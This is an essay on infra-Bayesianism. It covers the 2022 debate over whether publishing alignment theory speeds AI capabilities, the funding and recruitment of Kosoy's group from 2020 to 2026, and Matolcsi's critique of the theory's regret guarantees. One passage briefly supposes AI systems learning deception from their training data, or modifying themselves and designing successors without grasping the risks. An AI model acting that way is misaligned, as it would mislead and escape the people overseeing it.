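Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesianism and its physicalist extension on a public forum while MIRI withheld most of its own results. In his 2022 post *Principles of Privacy for Alignment Research*, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who studies abstraction, gave theorists a reason to worry less about publishing. Like MIRI, he started from the premise that alignment and capabilities research overlap, but he expected that hardly anyone would pick up a theorist's ideas. He did not much trust his own judgement on security and asked readers to argue with him, and several did.

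### Protection by obscurity

Wentworth's first premise is that people ignore new research by default. He estimates that the median paper gets about zero citations, excluding self-citations, and thinks most people who cite a paper haven't read all of it. An idea dies out if each person who takes it up passes it on to fewer than one other person on average. At a rate of 0.5, for example, ten readers pass the idea to five more, those five pass it to two or three, and the total levels off at about 20.

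His second premise is about why AI developers in particular ignore theory. Most theoretical ideas achieve little in practice, including most that sound good to intelligent people. The others usually need months of work, and often further insights or components that don't exist yet. Engineers know this, so they sensibly wait for evidence that an idea works. This gap between theory and practice discourages most people from trying to use a published idea and slows down those who do.

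An impressive demonstration removes this protection because it shows that somebody has already crossed the gap. Fame can also remove it, since people read a famous researcher's theories even before there is a demonstration. Wentworth concluded that theorists don't need to worry much about privacy if they publish no such demonstrations, are little known outside alignment, and are not working on something that would directly and immediately make AI much more capable.

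Infra-Bayesianism seems to meet these conditions. In a reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, Kosoy wrote that everything of substance in her posts was notoriously hard to understand and that few readers followed the definitions and proofs. Later announcements drew little discussion. A new paper on infra-Bayesian decision-making that Kosoy posted in April 2025 received 77 points and four comments, and a set of video lectures the year before received 75 points and no comments.

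Wentworth pointed out that researchers who rely on obscurity have to remain obscure. If they become famous or produce a striking demonstration, people may go back and read their old posts. The researchers may then have to hide their new work to protect the old. This is a problem mainly if the early work turns out to be important, which is also when protecting it matters most.

Wentworth recommended stricter rules for research with an obvious and immediate use. He thought even a handful of readers would be too many, so the researcher should not publish it and perhaps should not tell anyone. Most such secrecy could be temporary, lasting until a small test showed whether the idea worked. He thought precautions against spies made sense only if an adversary was likely to take an interest and the research would bring very large gains at once. In less extreme cases, he was fairly relaxed about a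 government agency reading his private documents, since it would presumably keep what it stole to itself.

Wentworth also discussed the unilateralist's curse: when several people have the same risky idea, the one who worries least decides whether it becomes public. But an idea that many people have had will probably not stay secret for long. He thought it was usually fine to repeat something already public, because an idea that had not spread the first time probably would not spread the second time.

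Wentworth's advice reverses MIRI's default for most theory, and makes secrecy the exception that needs a reason.

### The pioneers

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, worried about the few pioneers who look for the next big idea in AI long before it arrives, not about the many engineers who follow whatever is popular. He compared the most impressive AI to the fastest vehicle in the world. In his analogy, newspapers follow a race between two trains while somebody is trying to build the first rocket and is stuck for lack of better heat-resistant tiles. That person ignores the trains and reads the obscure literature on tiles.

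Wentworth more or less agreed that this was how he expected someone to build very powerful AI. There was so little technical research on abstraction that a pioneer looking for it could easily find his, and after a few days' study they could recognise a useful theory without a demonstration. Reading the work might interest the pioneer in alignment, but Wentworth could not count on that. He conceded that obscurity gives much less protection against people who know what they are looking for.

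Byrnes doubted that readers would absorb the warnings along with the ideas. He takes insights from writers such as Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker while ignoring what they say about alignment, and he assumed that others read him the same way. Ideally, he would secretly work out the whole path to powerful AI and then withhold everything on it. He admitted that working out the path would be hard. It would require foresight that MIRI thought it lacked when it chose to withhold almost everything.

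The objection applies to Kosoy's work at least as much as to Wentworth's. Few sources address how a learning agent could cope with a world outside its hypothesis class, and the posts on infra-Bayesianism are free to read. The economics literature already contained the decision rule and the update rule, but a pioneer would mainly want the connection to agents that learn, which the posts add.

### When harmless results add up

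Another commenter worried about judging each result separately. A theorist who sees no obvious use for most results will publish perhaps 95% of them. Later the theorist has an insight that combines with the earlier ones to clearly improve capabilities, and keeps it secret. By then 95% of what anyone needs is public, and another researcher could supply the rest, perhaps without noticing what it completes. AI will probably also be so important by then that many more people will be searching old alignment research for ideas.

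Wentworth replied that publishing 95% of the insights might reduce the average time before an outsider used them by about 10%, and that publishing all of them without a demonstration might reduce it by 20%. He compared the theory to a software library that is 95% complete. Nobody uses such a library, and a programmer who needs its functions will probably start from scratch. Even if the library were finished, few people would find it unless somebody demonstrated what it could do.

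Wentworth did not explain how he got these figures, and the analogy fits software better than mathematics. A mathematician can use a single lemma from an unfinished theory, but a library missing a twentieth of its code may not run. Wentworth did accept part of the objection, which was that if his work was useful for alignment, it would probably be relevant to capabilities too. He was therefore most likely to regret publishing in the cases where he might otherwise have succeeded.

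The two also disagreed about who would use a solution. The commenter assumed that alignment researchers would have to influence companies or governments. Wentworth thought that a team able to solve alignment would understand intelligence well enough to build powerful AI itself, and could raise hundreds of millions of dollars if it had a good use for the money. The commenter replied that the public, rival companies and governments would all turn against such a team if they learned of its plans. If Wentworth is right, obscurity does little harm, because his readers would also build the AI. Otherwise the theory has to reach companies or governments, even though publishing it is supposed to be safe because they aren't paying attention to it.

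### Weighing alignment against capabilities

A commenter suggested publishing any research that does more for alignment, relative to capabilities, than the average of all current research. The discussion produced a simple model of this rule. Suppose that developers build powerful AI as soon as the world has done C units of capabilities research, and that the AI is aligned only if the world has also done A units of alignment research by then. Everyone else produces r units of alignment research for each unit of capabilities research. A new paper contributes a units to alignment and c units to capabilities. The rest of the world then has to supply only C − c units of capabilities research before the AI arrives, at which point:

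Total alignment research = r × (C − c) + a

Without the paper, the total would be r × C. The paper therefore changes the total by a − rc, and helps if a/c is greater than r.

For example, let C be 500, A be 100 and r be 0.1. Without the paper, the world has done 50 units of alignment research when the AI arrives. A paper with a = 1 and c = 8 raises this to 50.2, so under the rule the paper should be published, even though it does eight times as much for capabilities as for alignment. But the AI is still unaligned, because 100 units were needed.

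Wentworth rejected using the rule on its own because humanity must do better than the average to survive. He preferred to compare the fraction of the remaining alignment problem that a paper solves with the fraction of the remaining capabilities problem. The paper in the example solves 1% of the alignment problem and 1.6% of the capabilities problem, so it fails his test. If all research passed this test, the world would solve alignment before it built powerful AI. But most research will not pass it, and a small improvement could still matter if nobody knows exactly how much alignment research is needed.

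Both rules assume that research comes in units that can be added up, an assumption the commenter who described the model called dubious. Wentworth admitted that he didn't know what to picture when trying to estimate the ratio for a particular piece of research. Regret bounds illustrate the difficulty, since there is no obvious way to divide the credit for a proof that serves both purposes.

### The case for being known

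One commenter thought that relying on obscurity was self-defeating. The commenter didn't expect to build a safe AI alone, and research that nobody noticed would not influence the people who do build powerful AI. Even if the commenter ended up on the right team, the work would first have to become well known enough to attract the money and talent the project needed.

The commenter also did not expect to solve alignment alone, so other people would have to build on the work. In theory, only alignment researchers needed to know about it. In practice, the field needed to grow, and much of the talent it needed was elsewhere in computer science. It would be hard to recruit those computer scientists while relying on them to ignore the field's work.

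The commenter added that many people want fame and status, and admitted to being one of them. A field where success must go unnoticed will lose such people to fields where success brings recognition.

The commenter accepted that publishing might advance capabilities, but argued that AI progress from theoretical insight is more likely to end well than progress by trial and error, even if it produces powerful AI sooner. The commenter thought this was especially true if the same insights help with alignment. The commenter tried to discourage anyone from using the work to advance capabilities, but regarded some risk as inevitable and was "by no means confident" of having thought the matter through correctly.

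This reasoning works best if theory replaces trial and error, but developers may treat a published theorem as one more thing to try. If a company adds an algorithm from a paper to a system that nobody understands, powerful AI arrives sooner and the company still doesn't understand it. The commenter's argument requires developers to come to depend on theory, and a few published results can't bring that about.

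Wentworth answered that most foundational work does not need a wide audience. He argued that people who think carefully about alignment will realise that certain questions are crucial and look for answers, while engineers just trying to build more powerful AI are much less likely to ask them. His examples were how to find human concepts inside an AI's model of the world, whether an agent's goals will change over time, and how an agent's hypotheses can include the truth. He agreed that some later steps, such as connecting large numbers of concepts to their representations inside a trained system, would need many researchers, but said those researchers would need widely known tools rather than widely known theory.

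This answer is hard to reconcile with what Wentworth had conceded to Byrnes. If alignment researchers can find obscure work because they know what to look for, a pioneer can too. Infra-Bayesianism also tries to avoid his third question by using incomplete hypotheses, and anyone who wants an agent to act well in a complicated world has a reason to ask that question.

The commenter replied that some groups might use alignment research if it were well known, but build unaligned AI if it were obscure, though such groups might be too badly run to succeed anyway. More people might also take the risk seriously if alignment were a respected academic field.

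The commenter also said their own research was further along than Wentworth assumed, with a solid enough paradigm already in place and many open problems that others could start on. They thought it needed closer to ten people than a thousand, although solving the problems might produce new ones, as often happens in mathematics. A later phase might need different specialists, for example in neuroscience, experimental machine learning or hardware.

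The commenter argued that even if ten people are enough, fame would help to recruit the very best ten. This is a reasonable argument for publicizing the work among mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, who are the most likely recruits, but they are also the readers best able to turn a proof into a better algorithm.

Another participant had considered complete secrecy and decided against it for most researchers. They thought there was a real chance that early alignment research would contribute to catastrophe, perhaps as part of a long chain of work by other people. However, they expected any solution to come from a group, and secrecy makes collaboration and recruitment harder. Researchers with nothing to show also struggle to support themselves. They thought the most likely disaster by far was that a company or government would build powerful AI without adequate safeguards,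 either because no solution existed or because it didn't know about one, and publication helps in both cases.

The same participant passed on a story about the risk of ceasing to publish. In 1940 American and British physicists voluntarily stopped publishing on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that a very active subject had vanished from the journals, and cited this in a letter urging Stalin to build an atomic bomb. Stalin may never have read it. But if a researcher known for publishing on a subject suddenly stops, competitors may conclude that the researcher has found something.

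### What Kosoy would hold back

Kosoy made a similar case for theory in a later post, *AI alignment metastrategy*. Her preferred plan is to stop as much capabilities research as possible, develop a mathematical theory of agents until researchers can propose alignment methods with high confidence, and only then test those methods in small, increasingly ambitious steps. She wants theorists to order their problems so that results with direct capability applications come as late as possible.

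Kosoy contrasted this with the approach she attributed to the more safety-minded AI companies, which is to make a system more capable, align it, check the result and repeat. A company working this way has to keep each advance secret until it has aligned the new system, unless governments can stop others from using the advance. She doubted that companies could keep these secrets. They share many technical details, their employees move to competitors, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce because the details change along the way.

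Theoretical discoveries can also leak, but Kosoy considered this less dangerous because only some of them are useful for capabilities, and those usually need more work before they lead to a better system. If an advance rests on solid theory, there is also more hope of foreseeing its dangers. She compared the companies' method to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

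The first of these arguments is stronger than the second. The extra steps between a theorem and a working system, which are Wentworth's gap between theory and practice, slow down careless users as well as careful ones. But a developer can borrow an algorithm without studying the theory behind it. It may also be hard to leave the dangerous results until last, because the programme depends from the start on regret bounds, which often come with usable algorithms.

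Kosoy does hold some things back. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo raised the possibility that developers would make language models more powerful by adding something like reinforcement learning. Kosoy began to say what else might do it, then stopped because it was "not good information to have out there". Holding this back is consistent with publishing theorems, because people who work by trial and error can immediately use a suggestion about what to try next, but not a theorem about credal sets.

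After reading an account of MIRI's internal policy, which kept even the existence of some projects secret, Kosoy called the policy extreme. MIRI funded her but did not share its secrets with her, and she had already found its approach questionable. She thought it reflected too much confidence that MIRI could find the right course without outside criticism. She wanted MIRI to be more open about its management and high-level plans, though not necessarily about technical work on AI.

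### Has infra-Bayesianism advanced capabilities?

The participants in the 2022 discussion argued mostly from analogies and guesses, and did not point to an AI system that alignment theory had made more capable. There is still no well-known example involving infra-Bayesianism, but this is only weak evidence that publishing it was safe. AI companies do not disclose all their methods, and an engineer who borrows an idea may not cite it or remember where it came from. It may also be too early to tell, since it can take decades for somebody to make a theory practical.

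A more basic reason not to draw much comfort from the lack of examples is that infra-Bayesianism has not yet produced a method for aligning real AI systems either. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy said that her research had much less contact with experiments than some other mathematical work on alignment. She hoped to set up an experimental group to work closely with her. If that group succeeded, it would narrow the gap between theory and experiment that has so far kept the theory from being either useful or dangerous.

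Kosoy told Petillo that the theory might eventually help in three ways. Researchers might combine it with a future theory of deep learning, use it to design new kinds of AI that they understand mathematically, or design practical systems by analogy with simple ones whose safety they can prove. As a precedent for the third, she mentioned deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will bring and is analogous to a simpler algorithm that has a mathematical theory. The precedent also applies to capabilities, because an algorithm that theorists understand can inspire a more powerful one that they don't.

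Wentworth's first premise may also depend on who is reading. One commenter noted in 2022 that people have no time to read most research, but an AI can learn from everything in its training data. The commenter thought this was mostly good because it could make AI systems better at alignment research, though it might also teach them about deception. Wentworth considered it a minor issue, since an AI able to take over the world could come up with the ideas itself. Another participant was more concerned about AI systems at an intermediate stage, which might be able to change themselves or design successors without understanding what could go wrong. For these systems, a few difficult posts about agency could help or do harm, however few people had read them.

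## Funding, recruits and working channels, 2020 to 2026

Kosoy and Appel could publish their theory at almost no cost, but they needed salaries to develop it and wanted other mathematicians to join them. They received funding and attracted recruits irregularly.

### Who paid for the work

The agenda first received money in 2018, when Kosoy's post about it won the $7,500 first prize in a round of the AI Alignment Prize with 12 entrants. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev awarded the prize, and Paul Christiano, whose malign-prior problem Kosoy later tried to solve, funded it.

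A larger sum followed in November 2020, three months after the first posts on infra-Bayesianism. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) announcement lists $100,000 for Kosoy, the largest of ten grants in a regular round worth about $355,000. Oliver Habryka, who wrote the report on the grant, admitted that he did not fully understand the agenda and relied mainly on references, which were strongly positive and came from researchers at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. Almost all of them thought the agenda worth pursuing and funding, though not all considered it the most promising direction in alignment. Habryka also knew some of Kosoy's other research and her many critiques of other people's posts, and he was more excited about this grant than about any other he reported on.

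MIRI had expected secrecy to hurt its fundraising because donors would see less of its work. Habryka could read everything Kosoy had posted but still had to ask other people whether it was good. Publication probably still helped, because it gave the referees something to judge, and Kosoy's forum comments let Habryka form his own opinion of her as a researcher.

In April 2022 the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a new Israeli charity with David Manheim as its director and Kosoy on its board, began looking for a mathematician to work on Kosoy's agenda. According to ALTER's *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* (2022), the money for the post came from the FTX Future Fund, which gave away wealth from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After the exchange collapsed that November, ALTER put the rest of its FTX money in a separate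 account. Its bank blocked payments from international organisations, so it could not collect another grant it had already won. ALTER later returned all the unspent FTX money under a settlement. By then it had spent or committed about a third of the original grant.

A likely replacement for the lost funds was a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a random draw decides which of them directs it. At the end of 2023, ALTER announced a further $339,900 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants specifically for learning theory and mathematical alignment.

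In 2024 Kosoy joined Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The contract is with AshGro, an American organisation that manages money for projects like this one. ALTER is a subcontractor and employs Kosoy, who leads the research and manages a team in the United States.

Kosoy and Appel now work as the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Kosoy put CORAL's spending over the previous year at about $400,000 in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal on the funding site Manifund. That is roughly a twentieth of what MIRI spent in 2020. The money came from ARIA, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Kosoy did not say how much each gave, only that MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund paid her directly. The appeal was for a year's salary and costs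 for a third researcher, and it raised nothing.

According to ALTER (2026), CORAL has funding until about the end of 2027 from ARIA, the UK AI Security Institute and Open Philanthropy. ALTER now works mainly on AI policy and gives Kosoy's group only some administrative support. CORAL's position is better than in 2022, when the salary of its one new researcher depended on a company that was about to fail. But a mathematician thinking of joining could still count on only about a year of funding.

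### Two jobs and a prize

The first open call, in March 2022, was for someone to explain the theory. In *Job Offering*, Abram Demski wrote that infra-Bayesianism looked very promising but that several people he had spoken to had given up on the existing posts. He wanted someone to rewrite the theory from the ground up, help with a textbook and exercises, and edit new posts. Alignment researchers call this kind of rewriting distillation. Candidates had to be good editors and fully understand the mathematics, including topology, functional analysis and measure theory.

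The advertisement reached some mathematicians outside alignment. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared it with a discussion group for category theorists under the label "Not category theory", and suggested that they might be able to spot flaws in the abstractions. According to a one-word reply under Demski's post, someone got the job and produced some work, but the reply doesn't name them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit, separately paid Lukas Holter Melgaard £9,600 for a three-month project summarising infra-Bayesianism.

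For the April 2022 job, ALTER asked candidates for a record of proving original theorems and allowed the work to be done from almost anywhere. It hired Vadim Weinstein. A year later, ALTER (2023) wrote that its first hire for the agenda "was not as successful as hoped". Kosoy planned to give future recruits more guidance and to hire them only once she understood what they intended to do. ALTER also thought it needed a research manager, but it had no money for one and expected a suitable person to be hard to find.

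A third call, which offered almost no guidance, had already opened in September 2022, when ALTER announced a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the agenda by October 2023. Entrants could choose from eight topics, including infra-Bayesian physicalism, the mathematical definition of intelligence, and learning in environments with traps. They had to produce either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition with many natural properties. Kosoy would pick three finalists, and four judges would each score them from 0 to 4. To win, a finalist needed at least 12 of the 16 possible points.

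Kosoy's main reason for the prize was to find people to hire. She promised entrants no mentoring, though she expected to comment on well-written proposals. She saw it as an advantage that the prize would identify researchers who could work with little guidance. ALTER received one entry and judged it too weak to win.

Some comments under Demski's job advertisement help to explain this. One reader suggested a bounty instead of a salary. Another replied that they probably wouldn't take on such a long and difficult project for the chance of a prize, particularly if the result depended on somebody's subjective judgement. A third thought that tasks of a few hundred hours might need $50,000 to $100,000 each. ALTER offered $50,000 for harder work, and entrants had a good chance of getting nothing.

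The standard was also very high. Kosoy listed examples of results that would have qualified: theorems from her 2017 and 2019 papers, and central definitions from the infra-Bayesian posts together with the theorems about them. An outsider had about a year to learn a difficult theory and match some of its creators' best work.

### Mentoring

Kosoy had more success with supervised projects. She mentored the agent foundations stream at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced researchers, and later listed five of her scholars' projects as models for new applicants. In a typical project, a scholar took an idea from the agenda and explained it in more detail or more rigorously in an Alignment Forum post, sometimes proving basic results.

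In 2023 a US-based project independent of ALTER hired Gergely Szucs, a mathematician with a doctorate from Stanford. At the end of that year he was finishing work on infra-Bayesian physicalism, probably the study of quantum mechanics that came out in 2024 under the name Yegreg. He later taught a six-week online course, described in *Announcement Learning Theory Online Course*, for people with roughly the background of a university mathematics major. It started with classical learning theory because students need that before infra-Bayesianism.

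A group that included people from MIRI, MATS and ALTER issued a *Public Call for Interest in Mathematical Alignment*, which described the research as mainly non-academic and often unpublished, and the researchers as scattered. Well over 100 people had replied by the end of 2023, and the organisers began to put them in touch. The call covered several research programmes, so only some of these potential recruits would have wanted to work on Kosoy's.

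In February 2025 Kosoy proposed her own mentorship programme in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship*. She planned to accept two to four people, typically doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science, after a test with several mathematical problems. They would receive a stipend from the end of May to the end of August, have weekly video calls with her, and meet for a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. The best would become leading candidates for later grants or jobs. Kosoy then cancelled the programme because she could not fund it.

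For 2026 she became a mentor on a summer fellowship run by PrincInt (Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS). Her projects were much the same as those planned for 2025, but she no longer had to raise the programme's funding herself. She could offer exceptional fellows a paid research fellowship at CORAL afterwards only if funds allowed. It is too early to expect publications from this group.

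### Public posts and private chat

In her AXRP interview on infra-Bayesianism, released in March 2021, Kosoy said she posted "all of my work", "more or less", on the Alignment Forum. Anyone could read the posts, but joining the discussion was harder. A group read the 2020 posts together on Discord, a chat service, and people had to ask for the link to take part. Entrants for ALTER's prize could put technical questions to Kosoy and Appel in the comments under the posts or on a Discord server called MIRIx, for which they had to request an invitation.

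The LessWrong page for a more open event in spring 2021, *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, gave a public video link so anyone could listen to the same interview and then discuss it for 90 minutes. Participants posted their remaining questions under the announcement, and Kosoy and Appel answered many of them there at length. One commenter asked Appel to check a private message about an invitation to MIRIx, and the request had to be repeated twice.

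Kosoy and Appel admitted people who asked in good faith to the Discord server, so it did not make the research secret. But explanations given there helped only members, while people looking up the theory today can still read the public answers from 2021. This matters more for infra-Bayesianism than for an easier subject, because many readers needed someone to explain the posts to them.

"More or less" also covered some results that Kosoy mentioned long before she published them in full. When a participant in the 2021 event asked about planning for the worst case, she cited an unpublished theorem that, in some sense, any guarantee of a minimum expected utility can be put in infra-Bayesian form. Under Demski's advertisement, she reported new regret bounds for a class of bandits. Her May 2024 master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem gave a full treatment of similar bandits (Kosoy,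 *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2024). This is still very different from MIRI's policy, because readers knew the results existed and could ask about them, even though they couldn't yet check the proofs.

The thesis was part of a move towards universities. Kosoy is now a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Haifa, and describes her doctoral research and her work for CORAL and ALTER as "one and the same". Two 2025 papers, Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* and Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning*, list both the Technion and CORAL. She still announces new papers on LessWrong, but an adviser and examiners must assess a thesis, unlike a forum post.

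### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

Soares has said that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that their progress does not grow in proportion to their number. If so, funding more of them will achieve little. Kosoy assumes the opposite when she appeals for recruits. She says that the learning-theoretic agenda has many "shovel-ready" directions that people can pursue in parallel, but too few researchers.

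Kosoy's claim about problems and Soares's claim about people could both be true. An agenda may have 20 separate problems ready to work on, but if each newcomer needs a weekly call with the same person, that person's time limits how many problems the newcomers can solve.

The publications up to 2025 fit this explanation fairly well. Kosoy and Appel wrote the thesis and both 2025 papers without a new co-author. The newcomers' known work consists of the MATS projects, the study of quantum mechanics, Ogren's repair of infra-Bayesian physicalism and whatever the person hired in 2022 produced. Kosoy helped with the quantum mechanics, and Ogren credited her with all the mathematics in the repair. No publication by Weinstein appears in ALTER's later updates. The recruits helped by making more of Kosoy's ideas available to other people, but they had not yet produced major results of their own.

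This is weak evidence for Soares's view, though, because so few people had the chance. The 2025 programme would have been a better test, with two to four trained mathematicians working through the summer on problems Kosoy had chosen as suitable. It failed for lack of money before anyone could find out whether they would stack. The appeal for a third researcher also failed for lack of money.

In 2026 a larger group, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, published *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, which turned part of the theory into a working program. Neither Kosoy nor Appel is among the paper's 15 authors. Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago mentored the other 14, who came from universities in several countries and share first authorship. They worked through SPAR, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors,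 and SPAR and the nonprofit Kairos covered the costs.

This one project probably led more newcomers to publish on infra-Bayesianism than all of Kosoy's earlier calls combined. The group built its program from definitions that Kosoy, Appel and others had posted online, so the project depended on open publication. It also shows that someone outside CORAL can supervise work on the theory. But a program is easier to divide among 14 people than a search for new theorems, so Soares could accept this result and still doubt that a larger CORAL would solve the agenda's hard problems much faster.

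Kosoy planned to do most of the mentoring in 2025 herself. Even with steady funding, a programme of that size would add only a handful of people a year unless some of them, like Szucs and Rapoport, later taught others.

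## How readers criticised and rewrote the theory

The most detailed criticism of infra-Bayesianism came from David Matolcsi, a pure mathematician who studied the theory for three and a half months at MATS with Kosoy as his mentor. On 28 February 2023 he published the post *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, for people thinking of working on the theory, and a technical companion post, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*.

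Matolcsi found many definitions and some conjectures in the long posts of 2020, but hardly any property that Kosoy and Appel could prove for an infra-Bayesian agent and not for AIXI. He had assumed that the posts solved most of the problems they began with. He did not blame Kosoy and Appel, since the problems are hard and only two people had worked on them for a few years. But he thought newcomers had little reason beyond Kosoy's intuition to prefer this approach. He advised them to pick a problem, try to solve it in their own way, and read the infra-Bayesian posts afterwards.

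Matolcsi also doubted that a theory of ideal agents would help with real AI. In his account, the best case for such a theory resembles chess. We can prove that a perfect player never falls for a four-move checkmate, and we can expect the same of Garry Kasparov without studying his neurons, because he plays almost perfectly. Matolcsi expected the first dangerous AI to be more like Napoleon. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but knowing the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian decisions would not have helped a British general predict his movements. According to Matolcsi's *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (2023), Kosoy's guess is that we will still understand real systems better if we view them as approximations of infra-Bayesian agents, but neither of them had evidence that could settle the question.

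### Low regret and absurd behaviour

Matolcsi tested the theory's guarantees by looking for policies that have low regret and still behave absurdly.

He began with ordinary learning theory. In each turn the agent chooses X, which has a loss of 0, or Y, which has a loss of 1, and then sees a 0 or a 1. All its hypotheses are bandits, so under each one the chance of seeing a 1 depends only on the action it has just taken. Suppose its policy is to choose Y while the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and X forever once the pattern breaks. If the observations are coin tosses, the pattern soon breaks and the agent chooses Y only twice on average, so its regret is negligible over a long life. But if the observations do alternate, it chooses Y forever.

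A larger hypothesis class helps only with the patterns it contains. The class of all finite-state machines includes one that produces the alternating sequence, but none that produces the sequence with a 1 in every square-free position and a 0 elsewhere. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so this sequence begins 1110111001. An agent with low regret for every finite-state machine could still choose Y for as long as it sees the square-free sequence.

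In the infra-Bayesian version, the agent also loses 10 whenever it sees a 1. Its hypotheses are laws that limit Murphy, the imaginary adversary who knows the agent's policy and picks the worst sequence the law allows. About 61% of positions are square-free. An agent that chooses Y throughout the square-free sequence therefore loses about 6.1 per turn from what it sees and 1 from what it does. The table applies Matolcsi's reasoning to three laws:

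| Law | Largest share of 1s Murphy can show | Loss per turn if Murphy shows them all and the agent chooses X | Loss per turn on the square-free sequence if the agent chooses Y | Does low regret rule out the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy chooses every bit | 100% | 10 | 7.1 | No |
| Every fourth bit is 0 | 75% | 7.5 | 7.1 | No |
| Every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 | 67% | 6.7 | 7.1 | Yes |

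Under the two weaker laws, Murphy does more damage by simply showing 1s than by showing the square-free sequence, so a policy can fail on that sequence without any regret. Under the strictest law, Murphy gains by tricking the agent. A policy with this failure then has a regret of about 0.4 per turn, so an agent with low regret for that law can't fail this way.

This improves on the classical guarantee, because the strictest law still leaves most of the sequence open. But a law must be fairly detailed to help. Matolcsi did not settle whether a hypothesis class small enough to fit inside an agent could contain a good enough law for every environment the agent is likely to meet. He called the direction promising but was sceptical that anyone would get a meaningful answer.

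Matolcsi's non-technical explanation describes a simpler game in which the agent only guesses the next bit. If every fourth bit is 0, and the agent has low regret for the law that says so, it will guess at least a quarter of all bits correctly in the long run, but not necessarily every fourth bit. On the square-free sequence, it could guess 1 every time and be right 61% of the time while getting every fourth bit wrong. Matolcsi would have preferred a proof that the agent learns the obvious pattern. Kosoy replied that what matters is how well the agent does overall, and that a wrong guess might make other bits easier to guess. Matolcsi conceded that this was a fair point.

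The guarantee is only a quarter because Murphy can foresee even a random guess, and one reader asked what justified that assumption. If the agent could guess by tossing a coin whose result Murphy couldn't foresee, it would also get half of the remaining bits right. This would raise the guarantee to 62.5%, just enough to rule out guessing 1 every time.

Matolcsi also found a failure that affects both theories. In the example, the agent's observations spell out a message in Morse code, which promises 1,000 zeros if the agent keeps choosing Y until turn 1,000. The zeros never come, and a new message promises 10,000 of them after turn 10,000. An agent may obey for a large part of its life if its prior favours hypotheses in which the messages are true and includes few other explanations for the code. Matolcsi thought a prior favouring simple hypotheses might solve this in both theories.

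### The hot stove

People learn that a hot stove burns them without understanding the rest of the world, and infra-Bayesianism is meant to give agents the same ability. Matolcsi described an agent that has learned this law about the stove. It is raining and the agent has stubbed its toe, which fits its expectation that the adversary Murphy controls everything else. When the rain stops, the agent suspects that Murphy is luring it to the stove, and keeps away. Then it finds a coin. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more than an unburned hand, so the agent can't use any of its laws to explain why Murphy would allow both. A bound on regret no longer restricts what the agent does, and it may touch the stove.

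Matolcsi admitted that the story was somewhat unfair, since the problem arises only if the agent's laws leave a lot of good luck unexplained. One remedy would be a law that also limits the average loss from everything except the stove. But the period that the average should cover is hard to choose. A law about every 100 turns fails in a world where the runs of good and bad luck keep getting longer. A law about the agent's whole lifetime may be impossible to learn. For example, the stove might burn the agent for the first half of its life and then turn things to gold. The agent can test this only by burning its hand for half its life, however long it lives.

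Kosoy replied that an agent which touches the stove is exploring, because under some of its hypotheses touching the stove is sometimes good. She compared it to early chemists, who may have looked just as foolish to their neighbours. She also thought it natural to assume that a prior can be rich enough to explain most events and still be practical to compute with, since deep learning uses simple algorithms and works in many domains.

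Matolcsi answered that his agent had already explored the stove and burned its hand many times. He found it odd that a change in the weather could undo what it had learned, though he accepted that this might be unavoidable. Kosoy conceded that low regret does not guarantee that the agent will leave the stove alone. She expected an agent with a natural learning algorithm to touch it only if some plausible hypothesis gave it a reason to.

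She then tried a stricter requirement, that the agent converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true law. She called a policy robustly optimal if it is the limit of the best policies for slightly noisy versions of a law as the noise shrinks to zero. In a further comment she withdrew the idea, writing that it "makes no sense". Two laws can both be true if one is a more detailed version of the other, and there may be no single policy that is best for both. In her example, action b carries a loss of 0.1 and observation q a loss of 1, while action a and observation p carry none. An agent that knows nothing should always choose a. But under a more detailed law, choosing b might lead to p instead of q, which would make b the better choice.

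The example no longer works if the agent knows that its actions don't affect what it sees. Kosoy guessed that a requirement limited to such cases would be consistent if the agent could make random choices that Murphy can't observe. But hidden randomness would remove at least part of the theory's ability to handle Newcomb's problem. The coin that would strengthen the guarantee in the guessing game has the same drawback, so the theory's success with predictors seems to require weaker guarantees elsewhere.

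Kosoy tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may sometimes have to touch the stove. With a rich enough prior, it can never be sure that the stove always burns, because touching it might have some hidden benefit. Matolcsi's objection therefore still stands, although the two disagree about whether it describes a defect.

### Nirvana and the lack of results

A reader of Matolcsi's review objected to the Nirvana trick, which gives the agent unlimited reward whenever a predictor is wrong about it. The reader argued that if the purpose is to make the agent ignore those cases, the theorist could just cross them out, and suspected that the theory's conclusions only restated its assumptions.

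Kosoy answered that newer versions of the theory don't need the trick, and that the reader had missed the main point, which is learning. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can play some Newcomb-like games repeatedly without converging to the best reward. An infra-Bayesian agent provably converges to it, as long as the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would do in a situation with probability zero.

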